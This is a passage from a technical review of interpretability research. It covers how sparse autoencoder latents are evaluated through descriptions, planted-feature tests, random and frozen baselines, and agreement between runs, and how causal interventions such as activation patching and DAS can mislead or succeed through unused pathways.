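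Output descriptions also helped find inputs for latents that had seemed never to become active. The team tried about 1,600 prompts on each latent, and 62 per cent of those in the residual stream and 9 per cent of those in the feed-forward layers became active on at least one prompt. But sentences written to match the descriptions activated only 12 per cent of these newly active latents. Most responded to a prompt consisting of the start-of-text marker and a single word. The results therefore show that these latents can become active, but are little evidence that their descriptions were right.

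In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) compare a latent's weights with the model's weights, without using example texts. The encoder direction's inner products with the token embeddings indicate which tokens activate the latent, and the decoder direction's inner products with the unembeddings indicate which tokens it promotes. Liu and Deng count a latent as semantic if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and embeddings and its scores are concentrated on a few tokens.

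About a quarter of the latents in two Gemma-2 models passed the output-side test. That proportion depends on cut-offs that Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer, but the pattern across layers was more robust. In Llama-3.1-8B, many latents in early layers had coherent input tokens, but almost none had coherent output tokens. By the last layer, more than half had coherent output tokens. In Gemma-2, which uses the same vectors for embeddings and unembeddings, the results for input and output tokens were similar.

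Latents without coherent tokens may still have a definite function. Some influence attention, the mechanism by which a model draws information from earlier words, and a list of words would not describe that function. Liu and Deng used the weights of the next layer to predict which latents would influence attention. At the median, removing those latents changed the predicted attention weights at least nine times as much as removing comparison latents did.

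### Testing latents in vision models

Images have no words to attach activations to. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) therefore divided each picture into a grid of 16 patches and had a model caption every patch. A language model described a latent from the captions and activations of five pictures, then predicted its activations on ten others. As with text, the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

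They trained three designs on embeddings from three vision models and three sets of pictures. The ranges below cover the nine combinations for each design:

| Design | Active latents per patch | Explained variance | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | about 6,100 | 0.93–0.99 | 0.15–0.35 |
| TopK | about 2,400 | 0.90–0.99 | 0.02–0.16 |
| Matching pursuit | 100 | 0.89–0.99 | 0.28–0.43 |

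Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a short description can predict the latents. However, the embeddings have only 384 or 768 dimensions, and the first two designs used several times that many active latents, so their low scores are weak evidence against sparse dictionaries. Matching pursuit, which adds one direction at a time, was the only design here with a fairly sparse code, and it scored best overall.

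A score can also be low because the captions lose visual detail. When the researchers shuffled the captions, the score fell to about zero, so the captions did carry relevant information. In a survey, 16 people described two latents, for branches and for water, and predicted their activations. Across 14 pictures, people's scores correlated with the language model's at 0.62 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). Their task was harder than that of Conceptor's raters, who only chose the description that best fitted a set of pictures.

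The team also calculated a monosemanticity score, which uses another vision model to measure how similar the pictures that activate a latent are. This score did not correlate strongly with the description-based score, so neither can replace the other.

### Comparing dictionaries with human concepts

Another approach compares the learned directions with concepts that people have defined in advance. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) takes the predefined concepts from concept bottleneck models, which are classifiers that first predict concepts and then use them to predict the class. It compares the cones of the two dictionaries, or sets of directions. A dictionary's cone contains all the vectors that can be made by adding non-negative multiples of its directions.

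In a plane, the non-negative weighted sums of the directions (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.866) fill a 60-degree wedge. The human concept (0.866, 0.5) lies inside the wedge, so a weighted sum can reproduce it exactly. For the concept (0, 1), which lies outside, the closest vector in the wedge is (0.433, 0.75), which has 75 per cent of the concept's squared length. Coverage is this proportion calculated over all human concepts, with a penalty for sums that use many directions.

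Rocchi and colleagues compared trained TopK autoencoders with untrained ones. R² measures how well a linear function of all the latents predicts the human concepts' scores. F1 measures how well the 20 strongest latents for a picture match its 20 strongest human concepts, with 1 for a perfect match. Two of the six comparisons gave:

| Pictures and vision model | Dictionary | Coverage | R² | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
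| Birds (CUB), ResNet-50 | Trained | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| | Untrained | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| ImageNet, ViT | Trained | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| | Untrained | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The untrained dictionaries have higher coverage. This can happen because directions can produce every vector in a space regardless of what they mean, as three directions 120 degrees apart do in a plane. R² distinguishes the dictionaries well on ImageNet but much less well on the bird pictures. The low F1 values suggest that few latents match a human concept one to one, even where the dictionary as a whole contains the information.

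These results also weaken the ranking of designs. Rocchi and colleagues favour ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders partly for their coverage. On the bird pictures with ResNet-50, that coverage was about 0.73, not far above the untrained dictionary's 0.65. Both designs also had the highest R² there, at 0.98, but their F1 was only 0.07, below TopK's 0.09.

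## Controlled tests with planted features and random baselines

The untrained dictionaries in the study by Rocchi and colleagues served as a control. Two kinds of control can help show whether a method finds real structure. In the first, researchers plant known directions in artificial data and measure feature recovery, the share of those directions that the method finds. In the second, they run the method where there should be little to find, as Golechha and colleagues did with nonsense categories, and check whether its scores drop.

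### Recovering 3,200 planted directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 random directions, each a unit vector, in a 100-dimensional space. Each artificial activation was a weighted sum of about 20 of them, with positive weights around 1. They trained four designs of sparse autoencoder on these activations, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, to match the number and sparsity of the planted directions. They then measured the cosine similarity between each planted direction and the closest learned one. If the learned directions were random, this similarity would typically be about 0.34.

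In the first setting, all directions occurred equally often. In the second, their frequencies ranged from about one input in 16 to one in 300,000, because concepts in real text also differ widely in frequency.

| Design | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

With equal frequencies, BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200 directions to within a cosine of 0.8. Yet the three failing designs explained about 0.67 of the variance in this setting, and all four designs explained about 0.71 in the other. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the directions, so the other designs or their training caused the failures. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on every input allows fewer alternative solutions.

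A rough calculation shows how a wrong dictionary can reconstruct so much. A direction with a cosine of 0.34 to an activation accounts for 0.34², or about 12 per cent, of its squared length. If each further direction accounted for the same share of what was left, 20 directions would leave 0.88²⁰, or about 8 per cent, unexplained. A search that used enough directions could therefore reconstruct most of any vector in this space from a random dictionary of this size, so an explained variance of 0.67 is very weak evidence that the directions are right.

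When some directions occurred more often than others, the autoencoders recovered almost only the most frequent ones. In this test, the most frequent 8 per cent of directions account for just over half of all occurrences, and the most frequent 43 per cent for about 99 per cent. The low recovery rates therefore matter less for describing typical inputs than for finding a rare concept.

The planted directions were independent of each other, unlike real concepts. Korznikov and colleagues argue that correlations would only make recovery harder. But their artificial problem is harder than the real one in another respect. The compressed-sensing formula k log(m/k), which roughly estimates how many dimensions recovery requires, gives about 101 for their problem, slightly more than the number it has. For an autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B with 73,728 latents, 160 of them active, the formula gives about 980,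 while the activations have 2,304 dimensions.

They also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench, an artificial data set with correlated concepts. With 20 active latents, TopK's average cosine with the true directions was 0.64, compared with 0.31 to 0.44 for the other designs. The four designs ranked in the same order on explained variance. Explained variance can therefore help rank designs on the same data, even when a single value is hard to interpret.

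### When the settings do not match the data

In these tests, the researchers knew how many latents should be active, which nobody knows for a real language model. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* includes an experiment with 128 planted directions in which the number of active directions varies from input to input. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that TopK recovered 126 of the directions (98.4 per cent) with K set to 20, but only 30 (23.4 per cent) with K set to 50. A likely reason is that TopK with K set to 50 has to activate 50 latents on every input, so some are active when their concept is absent.

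This fits what *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* calls neuron resonance. A latent reliably learns a concept only if it is active about as often as the concept occurs. For a concept with frequency f in d dimensions, in the theory, the latent's activation frequency can range from roughly f to the smaller of √f and df, ignoring logarithmic factors. If a concept occurs once in 10,000 inputs and the space has 50 dimensions, the latent can be active on between 1 and 50 of every 10,000 inputs.

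The resulting method, Group Bias Adaptation, assigns groups of latents different target frequencies, for example from 10 per cent down to 0.01 per cent. During training, it lowers the bias of a latent that is active too often and raises the bias of one that is hardly ever active. The method recovered all 128 planted directions when its targets covered their frequencies, but only five when they did not. It therefore still depends on a setting, although a wide range of frequencies is easier to choose than a single correct value of K.

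Both methods are sometimes less sensitive than this. In another experiment with the method from *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, 4,096 directions shared 128 dimensions, only three directions were active at a time, and the autoencoders had four times as many latents as directions. Both TopK and Group Bias Adaptation could recover nearly all the directions.

Recovery rates also depend on how close a match has to be. A cosine threshold of 0.8 allows angles up to 37 degrees, while the threshold of 0.9 in the experiment with 128 directions allows angles up to 26 degrees. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* also proposes an adaptive threshold, set at one third of the smallest angle between any two planted directions. If the closest two are 60 degrees apart, a latent has to lie within 20 degrees of a direction to match it, so no latent can match both.

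A failure on planted data shows that a method can reconstruct activations well without recovering the features that produced them, even when the activations are sparse sums of directions. Success is harder to generalize to language models, because it may depend on the feature frequencies, correlations and sparsity that the researchers chose.

### Autoencoders with frozen random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that could not learn freely. They reasoned that if the usual scores measure whether an autoencoder has learned meaningful directions, restricting the learning should lower them considerably. They tested three restrictions:

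- The frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, while the encoder learns which of them to use.
- The soft-frozen decoder can change its directions, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- The frozen encoder keeps random reading directions. It learns only the thresholds for activity and the directions that the decoder writes.

The soft-frozen version came from an observation about ordinary training. After 5 per cent of the training steps, one JumpReLU autoencoder had an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, although most of its directions had hardly moved.

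The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and 500 million tokens of training text. In the main comparison, the best restricted version scored close to the fully trained autoencoder on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). The interpretability score is accuracy on the detection test. Probing measures how well the single most relevant latent predicts a property such as sentiment. Editing swaps latents between words such as "Paris" and "Tokyo", then checks whether the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language.

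No single restricted version achieved all three of these scores. For BatchTopK with 160 active latents, the averages over three training runs were:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
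| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder, whose editing score is much lower than the trained autoencoder's. The 0.73 for editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which does worse on probing. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, full training gave significantly better explained variance in all 30 comparisons, better probing in 21 and better editing in 20. Each version had only three runs, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the versions are equal. The claim that random baselines match trained autoencoders is therefore too strong, but the gaps are small for scores that researchers have used as evidence of meaningful directions.

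On Llama-3-8B, the soft-frozen BatchTopK autoencoder scored 0.75 on probing and 0.52 on editing, compared with 0.77 and 0.53 for the fully trained version. The editing result is weak evidence because the test hardly separates good dictionaries from useless ones on this model. One JumpReLU autoencoder with a frozen decoder collapsed, with an explained variance of 0 and probing at chance, but still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version. The editing score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving others alone, so an edit that changes nothing can score about 0.5.

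### How much the restricted versions still learn

The restricted autoencoders are not random dictionaries, since each still trains on hundreds of millions of tokens. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its random start r can have the form

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction perpendicular to r. The learned part 0.6u makes up 0.6², or 36 per cent, of the squared length. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the allowed directions have practically no chance of including a given concept's exact direction. But they can move a long way towards it. In 2,304 dimensions, the closest of 73,728 random starting points typically has a cosine of about 0.09 with the concept, and moving as far as the limit allows raises this to about 0.67.

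Tighter limits weaken this objection but don't remove it. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, only about 10 per cent of the squared length can change. Explained variance then fell from 0.79 to 0.69 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68, while probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64. The frozen decoder's directions can't change, and it still does well on probing. But those directions contain some information about the model, because the researchers drew them from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations.

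The encoder matters more than the decoder for interpretability. A description predicts when a latent is active, which depends on the encoder. Both versions with a restricted decoder train their encoders freely, so a latent can learn to detect legal terms even if the direction it writes is mostly random. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder instead, only about 30 per cent of the latents scored above 0.7, where guessing would give 0.5. The high interpretability scores of the restricted-decoder versions therefore show that a latent can have a good description without a meaningful decoder direction, but not that random activation patterns are equally easy to describe.

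Probing and editing also use labelled examples to choose latents. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with sentiment even if none represents it. The editing test goes further and trains a mask that selects which latents to swap.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design also train the three restricted versions and report the gap in each score. A large gap would show that the restricted part had learned something the score depends on, but not that the learned directions are the ones the model uses.

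### Autoencoders trained on untrained models

Another control randomises the language model instead of the autoencoder. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random values with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. In a second, they kept the trained embeddings and randomised the other weights, and in a third, they used the models before any training. For each version and layer, they trained a TopK autoencoder and scored 100 of its latents by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens.

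The scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped for the largest model, but the randomised versions scored lower for the smallest. The researchers also tested a version of the trained model in which each occurrence of a token received a new random embedding. Its scores were close to chance, so the fuzzing test can detect when there is nothing to describe.

The difference is that a random network still treats the same token in the same way. Every "the" enters with the same embedding, so an autoencoder can learn a latent for "the", and the description "the word 'the'" will be correct. Random layers need not destroy such structure. If an input is a sparse sum of directions, multiplying it by any matrix W gives

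W(z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …) = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂) + …

which is a sum with the same coefficients and new directions. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that random non-linear layers can even make their inputs look sparser. They leave open which effect explains the results for the language models.

Heap and colleagues did distinguish the trained models with another measure, the entropy of each latent's activity across different tokens. A latent active on a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight tokens has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the randomised models, it was usually lower and did not rise in this way. But high entropy is not enough to show abstraction, since the version with new random embeddings for every occurrence of a token had high entropy throughout.

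These results show that a high average description score is not evidence that an autoencoder has found something the model learned. Particular latents may still represent learned concepts, and Heap and colleagues say they are not claiming that trained models yield nothing more than random ones. The outcome also depends on the data. They note that earlier researchers, working with chess games, found that autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Unlike many simple language concepts, a chess concept such as a fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once, does not correspond to a single token.

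### Agreement between training runs

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared autoencoders whose training differed only in the random seed and found that they sometimes shared as few as 30 per cent of their features. They concluded that a learned dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a universal list of the model's concepts.

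Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, reply that much better agreement is possible. They pair each direction in one dictionary with a different direction in the other to maximize the average cosine, ignoring signs. With TopK autoencoders on a language model's activations, this average reached about 0.80. Unrelated dictionaries would score far lower, about 0.09 for 65,536 random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions.

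The two results conflict less than they appear to, because one is an average cosine and the other is a share of matching latents. An average of 0.80 could mean that 78 per cent of the directions match perfectly and the rest are unrelated, or that every pair has a cosine of 0.80, in which case a threshold of 0.9 would find no overlap. Even similar dictionaries can describe the same input differently, as the two autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M did.

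Song and colleagues also tested their measure on planted directions. With 16 directions in eight dimensions and three active at a time, TopK's average cosine with the true directions was 0.97, compared with 0.63 for a standard autoencoder with an L1 penalty. By a rough calculation, two random dictionaries of this size would score about 0.6, so the standard autoencoder did little better than chance. During training, the agreement between runs closely followed the agreement with the planted directions, which suggests that researchers could use agreement between runs as a substitute when the true directions are unknown.

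Agreement between runs is a less reliable substitute when the dictionary has the wrong size. With 160 latents for 80 planted directions, recovery was 0.95 but agreement was only 0.77, because several latents could match the same planted direction about equally well and different runs found different ones. With 80 latents for 800 planted directions, recovery fell to 0.75 and agreement to 0.60. Low agreement can therefore mean that a dictionary is too small to hold all the true directions, or that it is too large, even if it contains them all.

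### Making the runs agree

The uniqueness theorems described earlier give some reason to expect consistent TopK dictionaries, but only under conditions that nobody can fully check on real activations. Other remedies change how autoencoders are trained. According to *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Group Bias Adaptation gives significantly more consistent latents than TopK on models with up to two billion parameters. Mutual Feature Regularization, another proposal that Song and colleagues mention, pushes autoencoders towards the same features. Archetypal autoencoders require each dictionary direction to be a weighted average of data points, which restricts where training can place it. Song and colleagues point out that such constraints may make a dictionary more stable but limit what it can represent.

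Agreement between runs is more informative when training does not impose it. Two runs with the same frozen random decoder would have identical directions, but these would not represent any concept. A shared anchor can have a milder form of this effect, so higher consistency after adding one doesn't by itself show that the dictionary has become more accurate. When agreement is low, someone studying a single dictionary should check whether an important latent appears in other runs before treating it as part of the model.

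## Testing by intervention whether the model uses a direction

Planted features and random baselines test whether a method finds structure that is really in the activations, but the model may not use that structure. A linear probe can't show whether it does, because neither the probe's training nor its accuracy depends on how later layers use the activations.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) cites a case in which a linear probe can detect a text's moral framing in a pretrained model's activations, but the framing has no measurable effect on the model's moral judgements. The framing's direction is almost perpendicular to the one that determines those judgements. A probe therefore shows only that information is present, and an intervention is needed to test whether the model uses it.

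### Edits that keep the reconstruction error

Write the decomposition as h = b + Dz + e, where the columns of the matrix D are the directions. The common interventions replace the coefficients z with new ones, z′. Ablation sets a coefficient to zero. Patching gives it the value it has for another input, and steering adds a chosen amount to it. In each case the edited activation should be

h′ = b + Dz′ + e = h + D(z′ − z)

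The offset and the error cancel, so only the chosen coefficients change. Suppose the directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), there is no offset, and h = (2, 1, 0.5). The coefficients are 2 and 1, and e = (0, 0, 0.5). Ablating the first concept gives (0, 1, 0.5). If the experimenter instead feeds the model the edited reconstruction, b + Dz′, the activation becomes (0, 1, 0). This also removes the error, and the experimenter may mistake the damage from that for an effect of ablating the first concept.

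Under a null edit, which leaves every coefficient unchanged, the first formula returns h exactly, but the second still removes e. Removing e can make the model's predictions much worse, as the rise in perplexity showed when Cunningham and colleagues inserted unedited reconstructions into Pythia-70M. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend further controls, such as random directions of the same length, replacement values that occur naturally, and measurements of outputs that should stay the same.

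Keeping e does not guarantee that any natural input could produce the edited activation. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give an example in which the natural activations fill a disc of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second of (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc, 1.41r from its centre. The paper also reports departures from the natural activations in practice, with mean-difference patching, sparse autoencoder reconstructions and learned subspaces. Such a departure is harmless if it does not affect what later layers compute, but if it activates a pathway that natural inputs leave inactive, the model may give the expected answer for the wrong reason.

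### The Golden Gate Bridge and sparse feature circuits

In the best-known steering demonstration, Templeton and colleagues (2024) found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. Increasing its activation steered the model's text towards the bridge, as Lee and colleagues recount. Park and colleagues had already steered "king" to "queen" by intervening in the last layer with a direction built from word pairs. Their theory does not cover concepts without a counterfactual pair, such as the bridge, or directions in middle layers, where the bridge latent was found.

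The demonstration showed that a direction learned without labelled examples can control a large commercial model in a way that matches its label, but not that the model relies on this direction when it answers an ordinary question about San Francisco. Testing that would require changing the coefficient within its natural range on such questions and checking the answers. Grant and colleagues mention experiments that go far outside that range, multiplying feature values by up to 15.

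Marks and colleagues (2025) test more directly whether a model uses a direction. Their method, sparse feature circuits, identifies latents that affect a particular task and gives a hypothesis about how these latents depend on each other. It keeps reconstruction errors as separate nodes, so the circuit still includes effects that pass through them. Lamsiyah and colleagues judge that the controlled interventions on grammatical agreement support a mechanistic role for the latents in the tested setting, though not necessarily in other tasks or texts. They add that gradients can suggest which latents depend on which, but that confirming a dependence requires removing and restoring the proposed path.

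### A patch that succeeds through an unused route

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that even a patch with a natural coefficient can mislead. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first carries a concept, with the value −1 or 1, but no later layer uses it. Later layers use the second coordinate, which is 0 for every natural input. The model therefore does not use the concept at this point.

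Now patch along v = (1, 1)/√2 from a source at (1, 0) into a base at (−1, 0). The inner products of v with the two activations are 0.71 and −0.71, so the patch adds 1.41v = (1, 1) to the base:

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second coordinate has changed from 0 to 1, so the output changes too. Patching along v transfers information about the concept from a coordinate that nothing downstream uses to one that is normally inactive. Patching either coordinate alone, or copying the whole source activation, would not change the output.

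To look for this in a real model, Makelov and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small the same kind of task that Cunningham and colleagues had used. After reading that Mary and John visited a store and that John handed some milk to someone, the model should name Mary. Makelov and colleagues searched for directions representing the order of the two names. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction by gradient descent so that patching along it produces the desired answer. They trained one direction in the hidden activations of a feed-forward layer that earlier work had found unimportant for this task, and another in the residual stream after that layer.

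The first kind of error is easy to make in a feed-forward layer. In GPT-2 Small, each such layer compresses 3,072 hidden numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space have no effect on later computation. Makelov and colleagues split each learned direction into a part that can affect later computation and a part that cannot. For the residual stream, they approximated the first part as the part that can affect three attention heads important for the task.

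| Patched part | Reduction in log-odds of the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Feed-forward: readable part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Feed-forward: whole layer | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: readable part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

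A reduction of 100 per cent would make the two names equally likely. The direction in the feed-forward layer lost most of its effect without its unreadable part. Patching the whole layer slightly favoured the right name. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in the same test, and it had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction to which those attention heads are most sensitive. Makelov and colleagues therefore accept the residual-stream direction as faithful to the model's computation and call the feed-forward direction an illusion.

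### The published reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, disagree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They reject the word "illusion" and regard such effects as facts about distributed representations. They also object to the test that removes the unreadable part, using a toy network from Makelov et al. The network turns an input x into the hidden activation (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second entry plus the third, so its output is x.

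Makelov and colleagues treat the third hidden unit, (0, 0, 1), as the faithful direction because it carries the input to the output. Patching along this direction from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. But part of (0, 0, 1) has no effect on the output. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and Wu and colleagues calculate that patching with this shorter vector gives an output of only 1.8. The test would therefore reject the faithful direction.

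The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the remaining vector short. Makelov and colleagues patched along the line spanned by this vector in GPT-2, which means rescaling it to length 1. Doing the same here gives an output of 5. But the test then does not distinguish the faithful direction from the illusory one, (1, 1, 0)/√2, because both leave a vector on the same line and both pass after rescaling. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40 per cent of its effect and the faithful direction keeps 20 per cent. Makelov and colleagues point out that the distinction is artificial in this network, because rotating the hidden space can exchange the roles of the two directions. They rely on the boundaries between real model components, such as attention heads and feed-forward layers, to make the distinction meaningful.

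Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. They argue that the first, which changed only 4.2 per cent of answers, failed to find any relevant structure, since GPT-2 solves the task in over 90 per cent of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share a signal, so three components with an effect of this size could together change the answer. Wu and colleagues' criticism of a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, is stronger. Each direction was fitted to a single pair of facts and tested on the same pair, so it may only return the source's answer.

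Makelov and colleagues found directions with an even stronger effect after replacing the feed-forward layer's weights with random matrices. They therefore think it unlikely that the layer really uses two directions whose effects cancel, and that the patch separates them. They expect misleading directions in most feed-forward layers that lie between two components exchanging information through the residual stream.

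### Comparing a direction with the whole activation

Tanyel and Ayvaz make the comparison with the whole activation a general check. They prove that if one splits an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up to the effect of patching the whole activation, as long as the changes are small enough for a linear approximation. In the two-dimensional example, patching along (1, 1)/√2 raises the second coordinate by 1 and patching along (1, −1)/√2 lowers it by 1. These effects add up to 0, which matches the effect of patching the whole activation. Patching one part can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole activation only if patching the rest has an opposing effect.

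DAS usually trains with a loss that keeps rewarding a larger effect, so it tends to select such parts. In one test on film reviews with Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the whole final activation had the same effect as replacing the review, as it must, but copying only the component along the learned direction had 2.98 times that effect. At the word "cherished" in layer 10, copying the component along the learned direction produced 0.86 of the effect of replacing the review. Copying the whole activation there produced only about 0.10, even in the more favourable of two contexts. When the attention patterns after that point were held at their original values, the direction's effect fell from 0.86 to 0.09, which shows that it had worked mainly by making later layers attend to a word they otherwise largely ignored.

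Tanyel and Ayvaz removed most of the excess by changing only the training objective. They trained DAS to find a direction whose effect matches that of the whole activation, instead of one with the largest possible effect. Across 18,221 locations in six models, the learned direction's effect came close to the whole activation's. They recommend reporting the ratio of these two effects. If the whole activation has no effect at a location, a learned direction's effect there is not evidence that the model uses that location.

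This check considers only the size of an effect, and a direction can produce an effect of the right size for the wrong reason. In the three-unit network, the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as the whole activation. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accept has a larger effect than the whole activation, 140.7 per cent compared with 123.6 per cent. The addition rule also requires perpendicular parts, so it may not hold for the latents of a sparse autoencoder, though the whole activation is still a useful reference for them.

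### Hidden pathways with known answers

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added pathways to four language models with up to seven billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' answers stayed the same, but an intervention could activate them. By switching the pathways off, Liu and Chen could test whether a successful intervention had depended on them.

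DAS readily learned directions that act through these pathways. With the three kinds of planted pathway that push individual neurons outside their usual range, 81 to 100 per cent of DAS's successes at choosing between "he" and "she" relied mainly on the planted pathways. On subject–verb agreement, the share ranged from under 1 per cent in one GPT-2 test to 76 per cent in one Qwen2.5-7B test. A high success rate can therefore come almost entirely from a mechanism the model never uses by itself.

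Measuring how far the edited activation lies from natural ones did not expose these cases. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures did worse than chance, because edits that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to leave the activation closer to natural ones than edits that succeeded by the normal route. Liu and Chen suggest that a small edit is enough to trigger a planted pathway, while changing the answer by the normal route often takes a larger one.

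Their own test restricts each neuron in later layers to the range it shows in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. The AUROC is the chance that the test ranks a random success produced by the wrong mechanism above a random genuine one, so 0.5 is guessing. It was between 0.82 and 1.00 for the three visible kinds of pathway. The fourth kind kept 128 neurons within their individual ranges and made only their combination unusual, and the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. More elaborate versions of the test helped on some models and tasks, but none was reliable on all of them.

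In the unmodified models, at most 0.8 per cent of the successes of standard patching and DAS depended on neurons outside their natural range. Qwen2.5-7B was a possible exception. When Liu and Chen barred DAS from both the direction it normally finds and the activations' main direction of variation, 49 of its 154 successes on agreement depended on such neurons. A similar restriction on Pythia-6.9B produced no such cases in 2,232 successes. The low rates are reassuring about only one kind of hidden pathway, because in the models with planted pathways the same criterion caught 80 to 94 per cent of the visible cases but at most 2.6 per cent of those that used unusual combinations.

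### When a backup hides a direction that is used

Ablation can also produce the opposite error. Makelov and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing a component activated backup components that are normally idle. Suppose two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, both hold the value 1 when a concept is present. The model passes on x₁, and a backup adds whatever is missing compared with x₂:

output = x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

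| Intervention | Main path | Backup | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ablate x₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ablate x₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ablate both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ablate x₁, hold the backup at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ablating one coordinate at a time would suggest that the model uses neither, although the whole output normally comes from x₁. Ablating both shows that they matter together, and holding the backup at its original value shows which path was active. With many possible backups, nobody can test every combination. Liu and Chen also warn that if researchers restrict later components, still later layers may compensate.

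With sparse dictionaries, this problem can arise in two more ways. If several latents share a concept, as the latents for words with S did, the effect of ablating one of them understates how much the model relies on the concept. An error-preserving edit also keeps e, so any information about the concept in e survives the ablation. An edit that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept, unless the experimenter has checked that the edit removed it.

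### Models that compute with named concepts

Another approach is to train a model whose predictions pass through a decomposition from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model from Guide Labs. A module between the transformer layers and the output represents the activation as a sum of concept directions. The concepts came from an annotation system that reduced hundreds of millions of free-form tags to just over 33,000 concepts and labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text.

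The score of each possible output word is an exact sum:

score = named concepts + unknown part + residual

The unknown part is a learned channel for information that the named concepts do not cover, and the residual is what remains after subtracting the named concepts and the unknown part. Any decomposition of a final activation splits the scores exactly if it keeps the error term e, because the inner product distributes over the sum. Steerling-8B differs because the model itself computes the coefficients and uses the directions to produce its output, so editing a coefficient changes the model's own computation.

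The loss in performance seems moderate. Steerling-8B came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark results of comparable open models trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation. In smaller models, the concepts also accounted for more of the prediction, and the residual for less, as training computation increased.

But the sum is equally exact when the leftover terms are large. Suppose one word scores 2 points more than its closest rival, with 5 points from named concepts, −4 from the unknown part and 1 from the residual. A list of only the named concepts would show a lead of 5 points instead of 2 and omit the unknown part, which counted against the word. In earlier models of this type, the unknown part is trained to be perpendicular to the named concepts, which limits the overlap but doesn't show what the unknown part means. Understanding it would require another decomposition,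 with the same tests as before. The split also happens only after the transformer layers have finished, so it can show that "legal terms" added 3 points to a word's score, but not how those layers computed the concept's coefficient.

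## Comparisons with simpler methods and use on deployed models

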